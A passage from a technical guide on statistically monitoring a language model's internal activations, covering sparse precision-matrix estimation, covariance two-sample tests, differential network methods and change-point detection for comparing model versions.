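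The graphical lasso is still the more convenient default, because it always returns a valid matrix and has fast software. According to Mateos and colleagues, the first algorithms needed a number of steps proportional to p⁶, while current ones can solve sparse problems with thousands of features in a few minutes. Keshavarz and colleagues prove their results for CLIME but run their simulations with graphical lasso software, so the proofs don't strictly cover the simulations.

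### Choosing the penalty

Mateos and colleagues give a theoretical value of λ = 2√(log p / n), which is 0.063 for p = 200 features and n = 5,300 samples. If the features were independent, the largest of the 19,900 sample correlations would be about 0.061 by chance, so this λ is just large enough to remove most chance correlations. The formula assumes that each feature has variance one.

Analysts usually fit the model at a range of penalties and choose one by a score. Keshavarz and colleagues tried 20 values and used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds ln n for every edge to minus twice the log-likelihood. With 5,300 samples, an edge must raise twice the log-likelihood by about 8.6 to be kept. If we treat each edge as a separate test, a pair with no true edge is given one about 0.34% of the time. A graph with 500 true edges has 19,400 such pairs, so we would expect about 66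 false edges. The extended BIC adds a further term for each edge that depends on p. At a common setting, this raises the threshold to 19.2 and reduces the expected number of false edges to below one. But a true edge then needs a partial correlation of about 0.06 to be found, compared with 0.04 under the ordinary BIC.

Cross-validation instead chooses the λ that gives held-out data the highest likelihood. It tends to keep more false edges, but it suits an operator who cares more about the distance xᵀΩ̂x than about individual edges.

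### Scaling and partial correlations

Multiplying a feature by 10 divides its off-diagonal entries in the precision matrix Ω by 10, so the graphical lasso penalises its edges less. *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical Lasso* (Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features. The off-diagonal entries of Ω are 1, 2 and 3, but the matching partial correlations have sizes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so the penalty is heaviest on the weakest relationship.

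Scaling every feature to variance one doesn't fully solve this problem. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* cites evidence that scaling can make the estimate worse when some features have many more neighbours than others. After scaling, a feature's diagonal entry in Ω is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variance that the other features predict. If R² is 0.9 for two features, both diagonal entries are 10, and a partial correlation of 0.1 between them gives an off-diagonal entry of size 1. If R² is near 0 for both, the same partial correlation gives an entry of size about 0.1, so the penalty on it is about ten times smaller.

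The partial correlation graphical lasso keeps the Gaussian likelihood but penalises partial correlations instead of entries of Ω. The graph it estimates depends only on the correlation matrix, so it could also use the rank-based correlations of the copula methods. Bogdan and colleagues prove that it finds the right graph under a weaker irrepresentability condition than the graphical lasso needs, which helps explain why it does better with hubs (features that have many neighbours). However, the problem is no longer convex and can have several solutions. The solution is unique if λ is small or the sample correlations are close to zero.

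The spike-and-slab estimator of 2026 also works with partial correlations, but it hardly penalises the large ones, which reduces the bias seen in the chain. Its one tuning parameter depends only on n and p, so a single fit is enough. In simulations with 256 features and 32 to 4,096 samples, more than 97% of the edges it reported were real in every setting where it found any true edges. None of six other methods both found a larger share of the true edges and reported a smaller share of false ones. When there are fewer samples than features, its objective has no maximum, so the estimate is whatever a fixed search procedure returns. Neither method appears to have been tested on activations in published work.

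### Is the precision matrix of a transformer sparse?

There is good reason to doubt it, because all 200 latents in the example configuration are computed from the same vector, the residual stream at a given layer. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, that vector contains the output of every earlier feed-forward block. Anything that changes it broadly, such as the language, topic or length of the prompt, can move many latents at once. If the monitor's features don't include this common cause, the precision matrix cannot account for it, and edges appear between the latents it affects.

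Suppose 200 features have no direct links but all depend equally on one unmeasured cause, so every pair has a correlation of 0.2. Every entry of Ω is then nonzero, but each partial correlation is only 0.2/(1 + 198 × 0.2), or about 0.005. With 5,300 samples, the standard error of a partial correlation is about 0.014, so no single edge would be detectable. The graphical lasso must still include some edges, because the correlations implied by its estimate must stay within λ of the observed ones. With λ = 0.063, each must be at least 0.137. Given the exact covariance matrix, the method keeps all 19,900 edges.

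The evidence from real models is indirect. In several models, nearly all the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction. A strong common cause would produce this, but massive activations explain part of it. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model to SAE latents on synthetic data, and its edges formed blocks that each matched one continuous concept. If real latents behave similarly, those belonging to large concepts could have many more than five neighbours.

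No published study appears to have tested directly whether Ω is sparse, but an operator could do so with the reference data. One way is to estimate Ω from 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 samples and count the edges each time. The count should level off if the graph is sparse and keep rising if it is dense, because more samples make weaker edges detectable. The operator could also look for very large eigenvalues of Σ, which suggest common causes. In the example with one common cause, the largest eigenvalue is 40.8 and the other 199 are 0.8. The most useful check is to compare how well a sparse model and the alternatives below predict held-out samples.

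### Allowing for unmeasured causes

Chandrasekaran, Parrilo and Willsky (2010), in *Latent variable graphical model selection via convex optimization*, assume that Ω would be sparse if we could also observe a few hidden variables. The precision matrix of the observed features is then

Ω = K − L,

where K contains the relationships that remain once the hidden variables are known, and L is the effect of leaving those variables out. K is sparse, and the rank of L is at most the number of hidden variables. In the example with one common cause, K has 1.25 in every diagonal entry and no edges, and every entry of L is about 0.006. One hidden variable thus replaces 19,900 edges.

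The method maximises

log det(K − L) − tr(Σ̂(K − L)) − λ(γ Σ_{j,k} |K_jk| + tr L),

where K − L must be a valid precision matrix and L may have no negative eigenvalues. The trace of L is the sum of its eigenvalues, so penalising it keeps most of them at zero. The constant γ sets the balance between adding edges and adding hidden variables.

The two parts can be separated only if K has few edges per feature and each hidden variable affects many features. A hidden variable that affects only three features looks the same as three direct edges between them. The method also needs more data. Its proofs require a number of samples proportional to p, compared with log p for a sparse model without hidden variables.

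Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the method on 216 monthly returns of 84 companies. The fitted model had 5 hidden variables and 135 edges, while the ordinary graphical lasso model had 646 edges. The model with hidden variables was also closer to the data, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) of 17.7 instead of 44.4. Both divergences were measured on the data used to fit the models, so they don't show which model would predict new returns better. But share prices do resemble activations in that a few shared factors move nearly all of them.

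A simpler option is to remove the common causes first. The operator can regress every feature on measured quantities such as prompt length, topic or the norm of the residual stream, as the study of attention heads did with the norm, and estimate a sparse Ω from the residuals. The regression coefficients must stay fixed after the reference period. Removing the leading principal components works without knowing the causes, but it makes the covariance matrix singular. With 200 features, for example, removing five components leaves a matrix of rank 195, which has no inverse, though the graphical lasso still has a solution. With either method, the monitor can no longer detect changes in whatever was removed, so it should track those quantities separately.

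Phi, Hippert-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) require the matrix of partial correlations itself to have low rank in *Leveraging Low-rank Factorizations of Conditional Correlation Matrices in Graph Learning*. This greatly reduces the number of values to estimate and the computing time, but they describe the restriction as strong and expect richer models to do better when samples are plentiful. With only 200 features, there is little need for this restriction.

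### When plain shrinkage is better

Shrinkage makes no assumption about edges. It replaces Σ̂ with a weighted average of Σ̂ and the identity matrix,

(1 − α)Σ̂ + αI,

and inverts the result. Ravikumar and colleagues attribute the idea to Ledoit and Wolf. With p/n = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the smallest eigenvalue in the earlier example rises from 0.09 to 0.36, so its inverse falls from 11.7 to 2.8. The operator can choose α by the likelihood of held-out samples.

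Shrinkage is better when Ω is dense, or when the operator only wants to know whether something changed, not which edges changed. It also suits residual-stream coordinates because the shrunken estimate rotates with the axes, unlike a sparse estimate. However, it produces no graph, and it wastes information if Ω is sparse.

The choice matters less with enough data. For 200 features and 149,000 independent samples, even the plain inverse of the sample covariance matrix is accurate, so sparsity is useful mainly for interpretation.

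### How many reference samples

In one set of simulations, Keshavarz and colleagues used p × d × log p reference samples, where p is the number of features and d is the largest number of neighbours of any feature. With 200 features and d = 5, this is 200 × 5 × 5.3, or about 5,300 samples. Their theorem has the stricter condition of a constant times p × d × (log p)² × max(w, log p) samples, where w is the number of new samples in each online test. When w is larger, Ω̂ must be more accurate because the test becomes sensitive enough to react to small errors in it.

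| Rule | Samples | Time at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| p × d × log p | 5,300 | 8 minutes |
| p × d × (log p)³, for w up to 5 | 149,000 | 3.6 hours |
| p × d × (log p)² × w, for w = 50 | 1.4 million | 1.4 days |

The last two figures omit the constant, which is unknown, so they indicate how the data requirement grows but not how much data is enough.

Another simulation suggests that the theory may be too cautious. With 100 features, the average number of false alarms per run fell from 0.12 with 1,100 initial samples to zero with 1,900. There were only 50 runs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The simulation generates Ω by multiplying a matrix with 20 random nonzero entries in each row of 100 by its transpose, which gives more than 99% of feature pairs an edge. The test therefore worked with a dense Ω and only 19 samples per feature, although the data were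 independent and Gaussian.

Activations will probably need more samples. A latent that is active in 5% of requests is active about 265 times in 5,300 samples, and two independent latents this sparse would be active together only about 13 times. With 149,000 samples, they would be active together about 370 times. Requests from the same conversation also resemble one another, so they count as fewer independent samples. A single feature with 20 neighbours would raise the smallest sample size from 5,300 to about 21,000.

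For a busy service, 149,000 samples is a reasonable target, since 200 features for that many requests take up only about 120 megabytes. The operator should draw the samples at random from a week or more of traffic, because with a reference recorded in one afternoon, the detector would flag the normal difference between afternoon and night as a change. The target is harder to reach with a fixed prompt set, which would need 149,000 different prompts.

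### A stability check

Before using the reference data, the operator can split it randomly into two halves, estimate Ω from each by the same procedure, and count the edges that appear in only one of the two graphs. Since nothing changed between the halves, this count measures how much the graph varies by chance. All requests from one conversation should go into the same half, or the halves will look more alike than two independent samples would.

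For example, suppose the halves have 480 and 510 edges, 400 of them in common. Then 190 edges appear in only one half, so if a later comparison of two model versions uses samples of the same size and also finds 190 differing edges, that is no evidence of a change. The halves still share far more edges than two random graphs of the same size, which would share only about 12.

Many of the differences between the halves will come from weak edges. With 2,650 samples in each half, the extended BIC keeps an edge if its estimated partial correlation is above roughly 0.08. An edge whose true partial correlation is 0.08 has about a 50% chance of appearing in each half's graph, so 100 such edges would produce about 50 differences. Comparing the estimated partial correlations as well as the edges shows whether an edge's strength differs substantially between the halves or its two estimates are close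 but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

The operator should also use the estimate from one half to compute the average of xᵀΩ̂x in the other. If this average is well above the average in the half used for estimation, the estimate is fitting noise, and the operator needs more samples or a stronger penalty. The comparison is also worth repeating with the first and second halves of the reference period instead of random halves. If these halves differ by 400 edges when random halves differ by 190, the co-variation was already changing during the supposedly stable period.

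## Comparing two model versions on the same inputs

Comparing two model versions is the simplest case for the monitor, because the operator knows the date of the update and a fixed prompt set keeps the inputs the same. The operator should compare mean activations first, since Minder and colleagues found that these can reveal narrow fine-tuning. Comparing covariance and precision matrices takes more care, and no published study appears to have used the statistical methods for doing so on two versions of a language model.

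### The size of a change

The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure the size of a change. Let Σ₀ be the covariance matrix of p features in the old version and Σ₁ their covariance matrix in the new one. If both distributions are normal with mean zero, the divergence of the new from the old is

½ [tr(Σ₀⁻¹Σ₁) − ln(det Σ₁ / det Σ₀) − p].

This is also the average log-likelihood ratio per sample after the change, which was 0.105 nats (natural-log units) when the A–B correlation in the chain fell from 0.6 to 0.3.

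For a smaller example, take two features with variance one whose correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The trace is (2 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3²) = 1.868, and the determinants are 0.91 before and 0.75 after. The divergence is ½ (1.868 + 0.193 − 2), or about 0.031 nats per sample. After 150 independent samples, the expected log-likelihood ratio is 4.6, or odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the new matrix if both were equally likely beforehand. The log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of about 2.8 across runs, so it would favour the old matrix in roughly one run in twenty.

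This calculation assumes that the operator knows both matrices and which pair to watch. Otherwise, the operator must estimate the correlations in both versions and, with 200 features, search 19,900 pairs. To keep the chance of any false detection at 5%, an estimated difference should count as a detection only if it exceeds about 4.7 standard errors. A 50% chance of detecting the same change then requires about 770 independent samples from each version, instead of 150 in total.

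The formula can give far too high a divergence when both covariance matrices are estimated from samples. With 200 features, 10,000 independent samples from each version and no change between them, the result would average about 2 nats, 65 times the divergence in the example.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

The classical test of equal covariance matrices compares the likelihood of the data under one shared matrix and under two separate ones. It becomes unreliable when the number of features is close to the number of samples. Li and Chen (2012), in *Two sample tests for high-dimensional covariance matrices*, drew 60 samples from each of two identical normal distributions with 40 features. The classical test wrongly rejected equal covariance in all 1,000 runs.

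Li and Chen's own test estimates the sum of the squared differences between all the entries of the two matrices:

tr[(Σ₁ − Σ₀)²] = tr(Σ₁²) + tr(Σ₀²) − 2 tr(Σ₀Σ₁).

Squaring the differences between the sample covariances would overstate this sum, because squared sampling errors are positive and add up. For 200 independent features with variance one and 1,000 samples per version, they would add about 80. Li and Chen avoid this by only multiplying different samples together. If x and y are two different samples from the old version, both with mean zero, then (xᵀy)² averages tr(Σ₀²). Two samples from the new version give tr(Σ₁²), and one sample from each version gives tr(Σ₀Σ₁). If the covariance has not changed, the resulting statistic averages zero. Its standard error is then about 2(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) tr(Σ²), or 0.8 in the example, where n₀ and n₁ are the two sample sizes and Σ is the shared covariance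 matrix. The test reports a change when the statistic exceeds 1.645 standard errors, for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Cai, Liu and Xia (2013), in *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery*, instead look for the largest single difference. For features j and k they compute

M_jk = (σ̂_jk,1 − σ̂_jk,0)² / (θ̂_jk,1/n₁ + θ̂_jk,0/n₀),

where σ̂_jk is the sample covariance in each version and θ̂_jk is the sample variance of the product of the two centred features. The test reports a change if the largest M exceeds 4 ln p − ln(ln p) + 2.72, again for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 200 features the threshold is 22.2, which corresponds to a difference of 4.7 standard errors.

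The two tests detect different kinds of change. The table gives the expected size of each statistic, in standard errors, for 200 independent features and 1,000 samples per version:

| Change | Sum of squares (threshold 1.6) | Largest difference (threshold 4.7) |
|---|---|---|
| One correlation rises from 0 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| All 19,900 correlations move by 0.01, up or down | 5.0 | 0.2 for a typical pair |

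*Multi-level Thresholding Test for High Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (2019) draws the same distinction from earlier studies. In one of Cai and colleagues' simulations, with 200 features and 100 samples per group, the covariances of four pairs of features changed. The test based on the largest difference detected the change in 94% of runs, while Li and Chen's test detected it in 10%. But the changes were often very large. Before Cai and colleagues enlarged the variances to keep the matrices valid, a covariance could change by up to four times the largest variance.

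The changes from fine-tuning could resemble either row of the table. A change along one main direction, as in some layers of Chopra's Gemma models, would favour the sum-of-squares test for neurons or residual coordinates, but the change in SAE latents could be more local. The operator can run both tests, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate, which keeps the total rate at or below about 5%.

Li and Chen's test assumes that no eigenvalue dominates Σ, which is probably false for activations. More exactly, tr(Σ⁴) must be small compared with [tr(Σ²)]². The ratio is 0.005 for 200 independent features, but 0.86 if one common cause gives every pair a correlation of 0.2. Cai and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which all pairs of 200 features had correlations between 0.21 and 0.4 in absolute value. Li and Chen's test raised false alarms in about 10% of runs instead of the intended 5%, while the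 test based on the largest difference stayed near 4%.

Skewed data cause a similar problem. On gamma-distributed data, Li and Chen's test had false-alarm rates of up to 15.5% with 32 features, but close to 5% with 700. *Two-Sample Test for High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Zhang, Wang and Zhu, 2022) reports that existing tests raise too many or too few false alarms when their assumptions fail, and replaces the normal approximation with a mixture of chi-square distributions. An operator with a fixed prompt set doesn't have to rely on either approximation.

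### Permuting paired prompts

Both tests assume that the two samples are independent. A fixed prompt set violates this assumption, because each prompt produces one vector from the old version and a similar one from the new version. Suppose two unrelated features each have a correlation of 0.95 between versions. The product of the two features then has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 between versions, so the variance of the difference between the two sample covariances is only about a tenth of what the tests assume. With 1,000 prompts, the true standard error is about 0.014, not the 0.045 they assume. An unpaired test would need a change of about 0.21 to raise an alarm, while a paired test would need only about 0.07.

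A permutation test makes use of the pairing:

1. Run every prompt through both versions and centre each version's features on that version's own mean.
2. Compute the test statistic. For the largest difference, take each prompt's change in the product of two features, average it over the prompts, divide by its standard error, and find the pair with the largest absolute result.
3. For each prompt, toss a coin. On heads, swap the old version's whole vector of 200 features with the new version's.
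4. Recompute the statistic, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 999 permuted values.
5. Report a change at the 5% level if the original statistic is among the largest 50 of the 1,000 values.

The operator must swap whole vectors, because swapping features separately would combine feature A from one version with feature B from the other and change the covariance between them. The operator should swap the vectors for prompts from the same conversation or template together, since those prompts are not independent. The sum of squared differences works as a statistic here without Li and Chen's correction, because the permuted values contain the same kind of sampling error.

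The permutation test's null hypothesis is that the two versions are interchangeable, a stronger condition than equal covariance matrices. An update that only made the features' tails heavier could therefore make the test reject. Dividing by the standard error, as in step 2, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Pairing also makes the test sensitive to trivial differences. With enough prompts, almost any update would produce a statistically significant result, and so might a move to another type of GPU. The operator should therefore run the old version twice, on different hardware and with different batch sizes, and compare the update's effect with the difference between those two runs. An operator who tests every release also needs a stricter threshold, because each test is another chance of a false alarm.

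### Why subtracting two graphs misleads

After a test detects a change, comparing graphs estimated separately for each version with the graphical lasso can locate the change incorrectly, even with unlimited data. This comparison lists the edges that appear in only one of the two graphs.

In the A–B–C chain, suppose the A–B correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the B–C correlation stays at 0.6. With λ = 0.1, the estimate for the old version contains the false A–C edge described earlier. For the new version, the method lowers the A–B correlation to 0.2 and the B–C correlation to 0.5, so it can leave out the A–C edge only if the A–C correlation is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The observed value is 0.18, and the method can move it by up to 0.1, so the false edge disappears. Subtracting one graph from the other therefore shows a change in A–C, although the true graph has no A–C edge in either version. It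 shows no change in A–B, the only link that did change, because both graphs contain that edge.

*A Bayesian approach to differential edges with probabilistic interactions* describes the second of these errors, in which subtraction misses edges that exist in both groups with different strengths. Sampling error also creates differences when edges are close to the inclusion threshold, as in the example where two halves of the same reference data differed by 190 edges. *Benchmarking precision matrix estimation methods for differential co-expression network analysis* reports that the choice of estimator strongly affects the resulting networks, and that very sparse estimators risk removing too many true edges.

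Subtraction also relies on both precision matrices being sparse, which is doubtful for a transformer. The difference between them could still be sparse if, for example, a common cause links all 200 latents in both versions and the update changes only a few relationships.

### Estimating the difference directly

Let Δ = Ω₁ − Ω₀ be the difference between the new and old precision matrices. Multiplying out shows that

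Σ₀ΔΣ₁ = Σ₀ − Σ₁.

*Direct estimation of differential networks* (Zhao, Cai and Li, 2014) uses this equation to estimate Δ without estimating either precision matrix. Its method, an extension of CLIME, replaces Σ₀ and Σ₁ with the sample covariance matrices. It then finds the Δ whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, subject to the two sides of the equation differing by at most a small tolerance in every entry. Finally, it sets the entries of Δ with the smallest absolute values to zero.

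Zhao and colleagues prove that the method works when Δ is sparse and correlations are weak, however dense the two networks are. Liu, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2017) review the conditions in *Learning Sparse Structural Changes in High-dimensional Markov Networks*. As they state them, no correlation in either version may exceed about 0.02 if every feature has variance one and six entries of Δ are nonzero (counting each pair once). Correlations between real features will often exceed that. The method may still work when they do, but the proof no longer applies.

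Yuan, Xi and colleagues (2015), in *Differential Network Analysis via Lasso Penalized D-Trace Loss*, start from the same equation but minimise a loss function:

¼ [tr(Σ₀Δ Σ₁Δ) + tr(Σ₁Δ Σ₀Δ)] − tr[Δ(Σ₀ − Σ₁)] + λ Σ_{j,k} |Δ_jk|,

where the last Σ denotes a sum and Δ is symmetric. With λ = 0 and exact covariance matrices, the minimum is at the true Δ. In the chain example, the same λ = 0.1 that misled the graphical lasso gives the right answer here. The only nonzero entries are A–B and the diagonal entries for A and B, although the penalty reduces the A–B entry from 0.61 to 0.25.

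Yuan and colleagues prove their result under a weaker condition than Zhao and colleagues do. Their method also needs less computation, with each step taking on the order of p³ operations for p features, compared with p⁴ for the earlier method. For 200 features, p³ is 8 million and p⁴ is 1.6 billion. The loss depends on the data only through the two covariance matrices, so the operator can replace them with rank-based correlation matrices. *Inferring Differential Networks by Integrating Gene Expression Data With Additional Knowledge* uses Kendall's tau in this way for features that are not Gaussian.

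Density-ratio methods avoid assuming that either version is Gaussian. Liu, Quinn and colleagues (2013), in *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio Estimation*, model the probability of a sample under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. In the simplest case,

ratio(x) = exp(Σ_{j≤k} δ_jk x_j x_k) / N,

where Σ is again a sum and N is the average of the exponential over the old samples. The method chooses the δ values that make the average log ratio over the new samples as large as possible, minus a penalty that sets most of them to zero. For Gaussian data, an off-diagonal δ_jk equals −Δ_jk. In general, both versions can have complicated distributions as long as the change between them has this form. Other functions of x_j and x_k can represent nonlinear changes.

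According to *Support Consistency of Direct Sparse-Change Learning in Markov Networks* (2014), finding d changed entries among p features requires new samples in proportion to d² ln[p(p + 1)/2], and old samples in proportion to the square of the number of new samples. For six changed entries and 200 features, this gives about 360 new samples and 127,000 old ones, ignoring unknown constants. This requirement suits a monitor with a long reference period and little new data better than it suits a fixed prompt set, which gives equal numbers of old and new samples.

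### How well the methods find changed edges

All the direct comparisons use simulated or biological data. Liu, Quinn and colleagues simulated 40 features and weakened 15 edges. With 100 samples per group, their density-ratio method clearly separated the changed edges from the others. So did the fused lasso, which fits the two networks together and penalises differences between them. With 50 samples, only the density-ratio method did. Fitting the two graphs separately performed poorly at both sample sizes.

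The 2017 review compared the density-ratio method with the method of Zhao and colleagues using 50 samples per group. As the number of features rose from 9 to 100, the AUC for identifying changed edges stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 for the density-ratio method but fell from 0.82 to 0.57 for Zhao and colleagues' method. Song Liu and Taiji Suzuki, two of the review's authors, helped develop the density-ratio method, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

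*Methods for differential network estimation* (2024) compares six methods in simulations, but does not include density ratio estimation. The simulations had 200 features, as in the example configuration, with 50 or 100 changed edges and 100 or 400 samples per group. The D-trace loss did best overall and a fused graphical lasso did worst. The fused lasso did much better in the 2013 simulations, but those used a different version of it, fewer features and smaller changes.

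Changes centred on one feature were the hardest to detect. When one or two highly connected features lost all their edges, almost every method detected few of the changes, and the fused graphical lasso detected none. An update that suppresses a single important latent could produce this pattern. Only one method was tested with 1,000 and 2,000 samples, and it improved considerably, so an operator with 10,000 prompts should get better results than those in these simulations.

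The methods also gave different results on real data. Applied to 139 genes in two types of breast cancer, each method flagged between 4 and 18 edges as changed, and together they flagged 36 different edges. Only one edge was flagged by all six methods, and most were flagged by a single method.

### Reading a list of changed edges

The D-trace loss doesn't control the number of false edges, so the operator needs a separate check. In an analysis of word frequencies on Twitter, Liu, Quinn and colleagues shuffled samples between the two periods 100 times and dropped any edge that also appeared in more than five of the shuffled results. This can let through up to 5% of unchanged pairs, which is about two false edges with 10 keywords and almost 1,000 with 200 features.

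For paired prompts, the operator can reuse the swaps from the permutation test. After each round of swaps, they estimate Δ again and record the largest absolute value among its off-diagonal entries. An edge stays on the list only if the absolute value of its original entry exceeds 95% of these maxima. Repeating the whole analysis on each half of the prompt set shows which edges are stable.

A "changed edge" can also mean different things. When the A–B correlation in the chain falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the three common definitions give different lists:

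| Definition | A–B | B–C |
|---|---|---|
| Edge present or absent | No change | No change |
| Entry of Ω | −0.94 to −0.33 | No change |
| Partial correlation | 0.51 to 0.24 | 0.51 to 0.58 |

The partial correlation of B and C rises because A now explains less of B's variation, although C responds to B exactly as before. Entries of Ω have a different weakness, since they change even if an update only rescales a latent. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

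Neither list identifies a cause inside the network. Suppose A equals 0.6B plus independent noise, and an update doubles the variance of the noise from 0.64 to 1.28. The A–B entry of Ω halves from −0.94 to −0.47, even though the coefficient on B is still 0.6. An edge between two latents in the same layer also can't be a direct causal link, because the SAE computes both from the same residual-stream vector, and one altered weight in an earlier layer could change dozens of edges.

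Finding changes in directed causal links is a separate problem. *Direct Estimation of Differences in Causal Graphs* assumes directed graphs without loops, while *Differential Analysis of Directed Networks* uses structural equation models, which can include loops. Both need assumptions beyond those of a Gaussian graphical model. With a neural network, the operator can intervene instead. If restoring one of the old version's layers in the new version makes the changed edges disappear, that is much stronger evidence that the layer is involved than the list of changed edges alone.

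### When the inputs change too

The operator often has only logs of live traffic from before and after an update, and users may have changed what they ask in the meantime.

Suppose requests come from two topics. Within each topic, two features are independent with variance one, but their means are (1, 1) in one topic and (−1, −1) in the other. If a share w of requests comes from the first topic, the difference between the topics adds 4w(1 − w) to both variances and to the covariance. With an even mix, the added amount is 1, so the correlation is 1/2. With a 90/10 mix, the added amount is 0.36, and the correlation falls to 0.36/1.36, or about 0.26.

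The weights haven't changed, and the features are still independent within each topic. But if we treat both mixtures as normal and centre each on its own mean, the divergence is about 0.065 nats per sample, twice that of the earlier change from 0.3 to 0.5. A covariance test would correctly detect this difference, but the update didn't cause it.

The remedy is a two-by-two comparison. The operator keeps a sample of prompts from before the update and another from after it, and runs both model versions on both samples. Here are the results for the example under two possible updates:

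| | Old inputs (50/50) | New inputs (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| New model, if the update changed nothing | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| New model, if the update added a covariance of 0.3 within each topic | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Comparing the two model versions within a column shows the effect of the update, and comparing the two input samples within a row shows the effect of the inputs. The logs contain only the old model on old inputs and the new model on new inputs. If the update changed nothing, the logged values drop from 0.50 to 0.26, which looks as if the update caused it. If the update added the covariance, the logged values are 0.50 and 0.49, and the operator sees neither change because the two almost cancel.

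The effect of an update can also depend on the inputs. If fine-tuning changed only how the model handles legal questions, the change would barely show up on a prompt set with few of them. To measure this dependence, the operator subtracts the update's effect on old inputs from its effect on new inputs. Covariances, with each feature scaled by its standard deviation in the reference period, work better here than correlations. In the last row of the table, the update adds 0.3 to the covariance under both topic mixes, but it raises the correlation by 0.15 under one and 0.22 under the other, which wrongly suggests that its effect depends on the mix. The operator can get a standard error for the difference by resampling whole prompts within each input sample, keeping both versions' vectors for each prompt together.

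The comparison requires the old weights, the stored prompts and the same frozen SAE for both versions. The system prompt and serving software must also stay the same, or their effects will be mistaken for effects of the update. In conversations, later messages follow answers that one version wrote, so both versions should process the same stored text, including those answers. If the new inputs differ partly because users reacted to the new model, the two-by-two comparison counts this indirect effect of the update as a change in the inputs.

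## Locating changes in stored activations

An operator or auditor may have months of stored activations and no record of when anything changed. They then have to estimate the dates of any changes by running offline detection on all the stored samples, 1 to T. Statisticians have tried the methods below on simulated data, share prices and voting records, but apparently nobody has published a test on activations.

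### Searching for one change

If the record contains one change, the operator can try every possible date. For a candidate date τ, let Σ̂₁ be the covariance matrix of the first τ samples and Σ̂₂ that of the remaining T − τ. The operator fits a precision matrix to each part, usually with a penalty like that of the graphical lasso, and computes the total loss

τ [tr(Σ̂₁Ω₁) − ln det Ω₁] + (T − τ) [tr(Σ̂₂Ω₂) − ln det Ω₂] + penalties on Ω₁ and Ω₂.

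The estimated date is the τ with the lowest loss. Apart from the penalties and a constant, half the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

Suppose two features with variance one have a correlation of 0.3 in the first 1,000 samples and 0.5 in the next 1,000. A single matrix for the whole record would have a correlation of 0.4. Ignoring penalties and sampling error, splitting the record raises the log-likelihood as follows:

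| Split after sample | Gain over no split (nats) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 (the true date) | 16.6 |
| 1,500 | 5.9 |

In *Change-Point Estimation in High-Dimensional Markov Random Field Models*, Roy, Atchadé and Michailidis (2014) developed this search for variables with a finite number of values, which suits latents recorded only as active or inactive. Because the exact likelihood is impractical for such models, they use a pseudo-likelihood, which adds up how well the model predicts each feature from the others. They prove that, for a change of fixed size, the estimated date is off by at most order ln(pT) samples. They also applied the method to the votes of the 100 US Senate seats from 1979 to 2012 and found a change around January 1995, just after an election that changed control of the House of Representatives.

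The search has to leave out dates near either end of the record, where one of the two matrices would come from very few samples. *A Scalable Algorithm for Gaussian Graphical Models with Change-Points* (Atchadé and Bybee, 2017) left out between 1% and 10% at each end in its simulations of the Gaussian version. If the search leaves out 5% at each end of a one-day log with steady traffic, it can't find a fault that began in the last 72 minutes.

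### A faster search

Trying every date requires about 2T graphical lasso fits, each of which takes on the order of p³ operations or more. Atchadé and Bybee avoid most of this work by alternating between the matrices and the date:

1. Start from a random date.
2. Improve the matrix on each side by a single optimisation step, without solving for it fully.
3. Hold both matrices fixed, compute the loss at every date, and move to the best one.
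4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 is cheap because moving the date by one sample changes only that sample's contribution to the loss. A still faster version uses simulated annealing. It proposes one random date at a time and sometimes accepts a worse one, but does so less and less often as the search continues. The average run times in simulations were:

| Search | 100 features, 1,000 samples | 500 features, 500 samples |
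|---|---|---|
| Every date | 550 seconds | 19,206 seconds |
| Alternating | 160 seconds | 7,018 seconds |
| Simulated annealing | 7 seconds | 259 seconds |

The last two rows are somewhat optimistic, because those runs stopped once the estimated date was within 0.5% of the record's length of the true date and the matrices were close to a reference solution. A real user doesn't know the true date, so they would have to run the algorithm longer to be safe. Both fast versions also had more trouble when the change was close to either end of the record.

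The accuracy guarantee is harder to use because it covers only searches within roughly √T samples of the true change, or about 400 on either side when T is 149,000. Atchadé and Bybee acknowledge that nobody could set such a range without knowing where the change is, but report that much wider ranges work well in practice.

### Binary segmentation and dynamic programming

The search for one change always returns a date, even when nothing changed, so it needs a rule for rejecting the result. Atchadé and Bybee accept a split only if it lowers the penalised negative log-likelihood by more than C × p, and values of C between 0 and 4 worked best in their simulations. After accepting a split, they search each part again and continue until no further split passes, a procedure called binary segmentation.

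Binary segmentation tests one split at a time, so it can miss a fault that appears and is later fixed. Suppose the correlation in the earlier example is 0.3 for 1,000 samples, 0.5 for the next 1,000 and then 0.3 again for 1,000. Splitting at both changes would gain 21.6 nats, but the best single split gains only about 4.9. With a threshold of 8 nats, binary segmentation would stop immediately and report no change.

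Dynamic programming considers all the splits together. Let cost(l, r) be the loss from fitting one matrix to samples l + 1 to r, and let γ be a fixed charge for each segment. The lowest total for the first r samples is then

B(r) = min over l < r of [B(l) + cost(l, r) + γ].

The algorithm computes B(1) through B(T), then traces back through the values of l that gave each minimum. This finds the best division of the record for a given γ, but a record of 10,000 samples has about 50 million possible segments.

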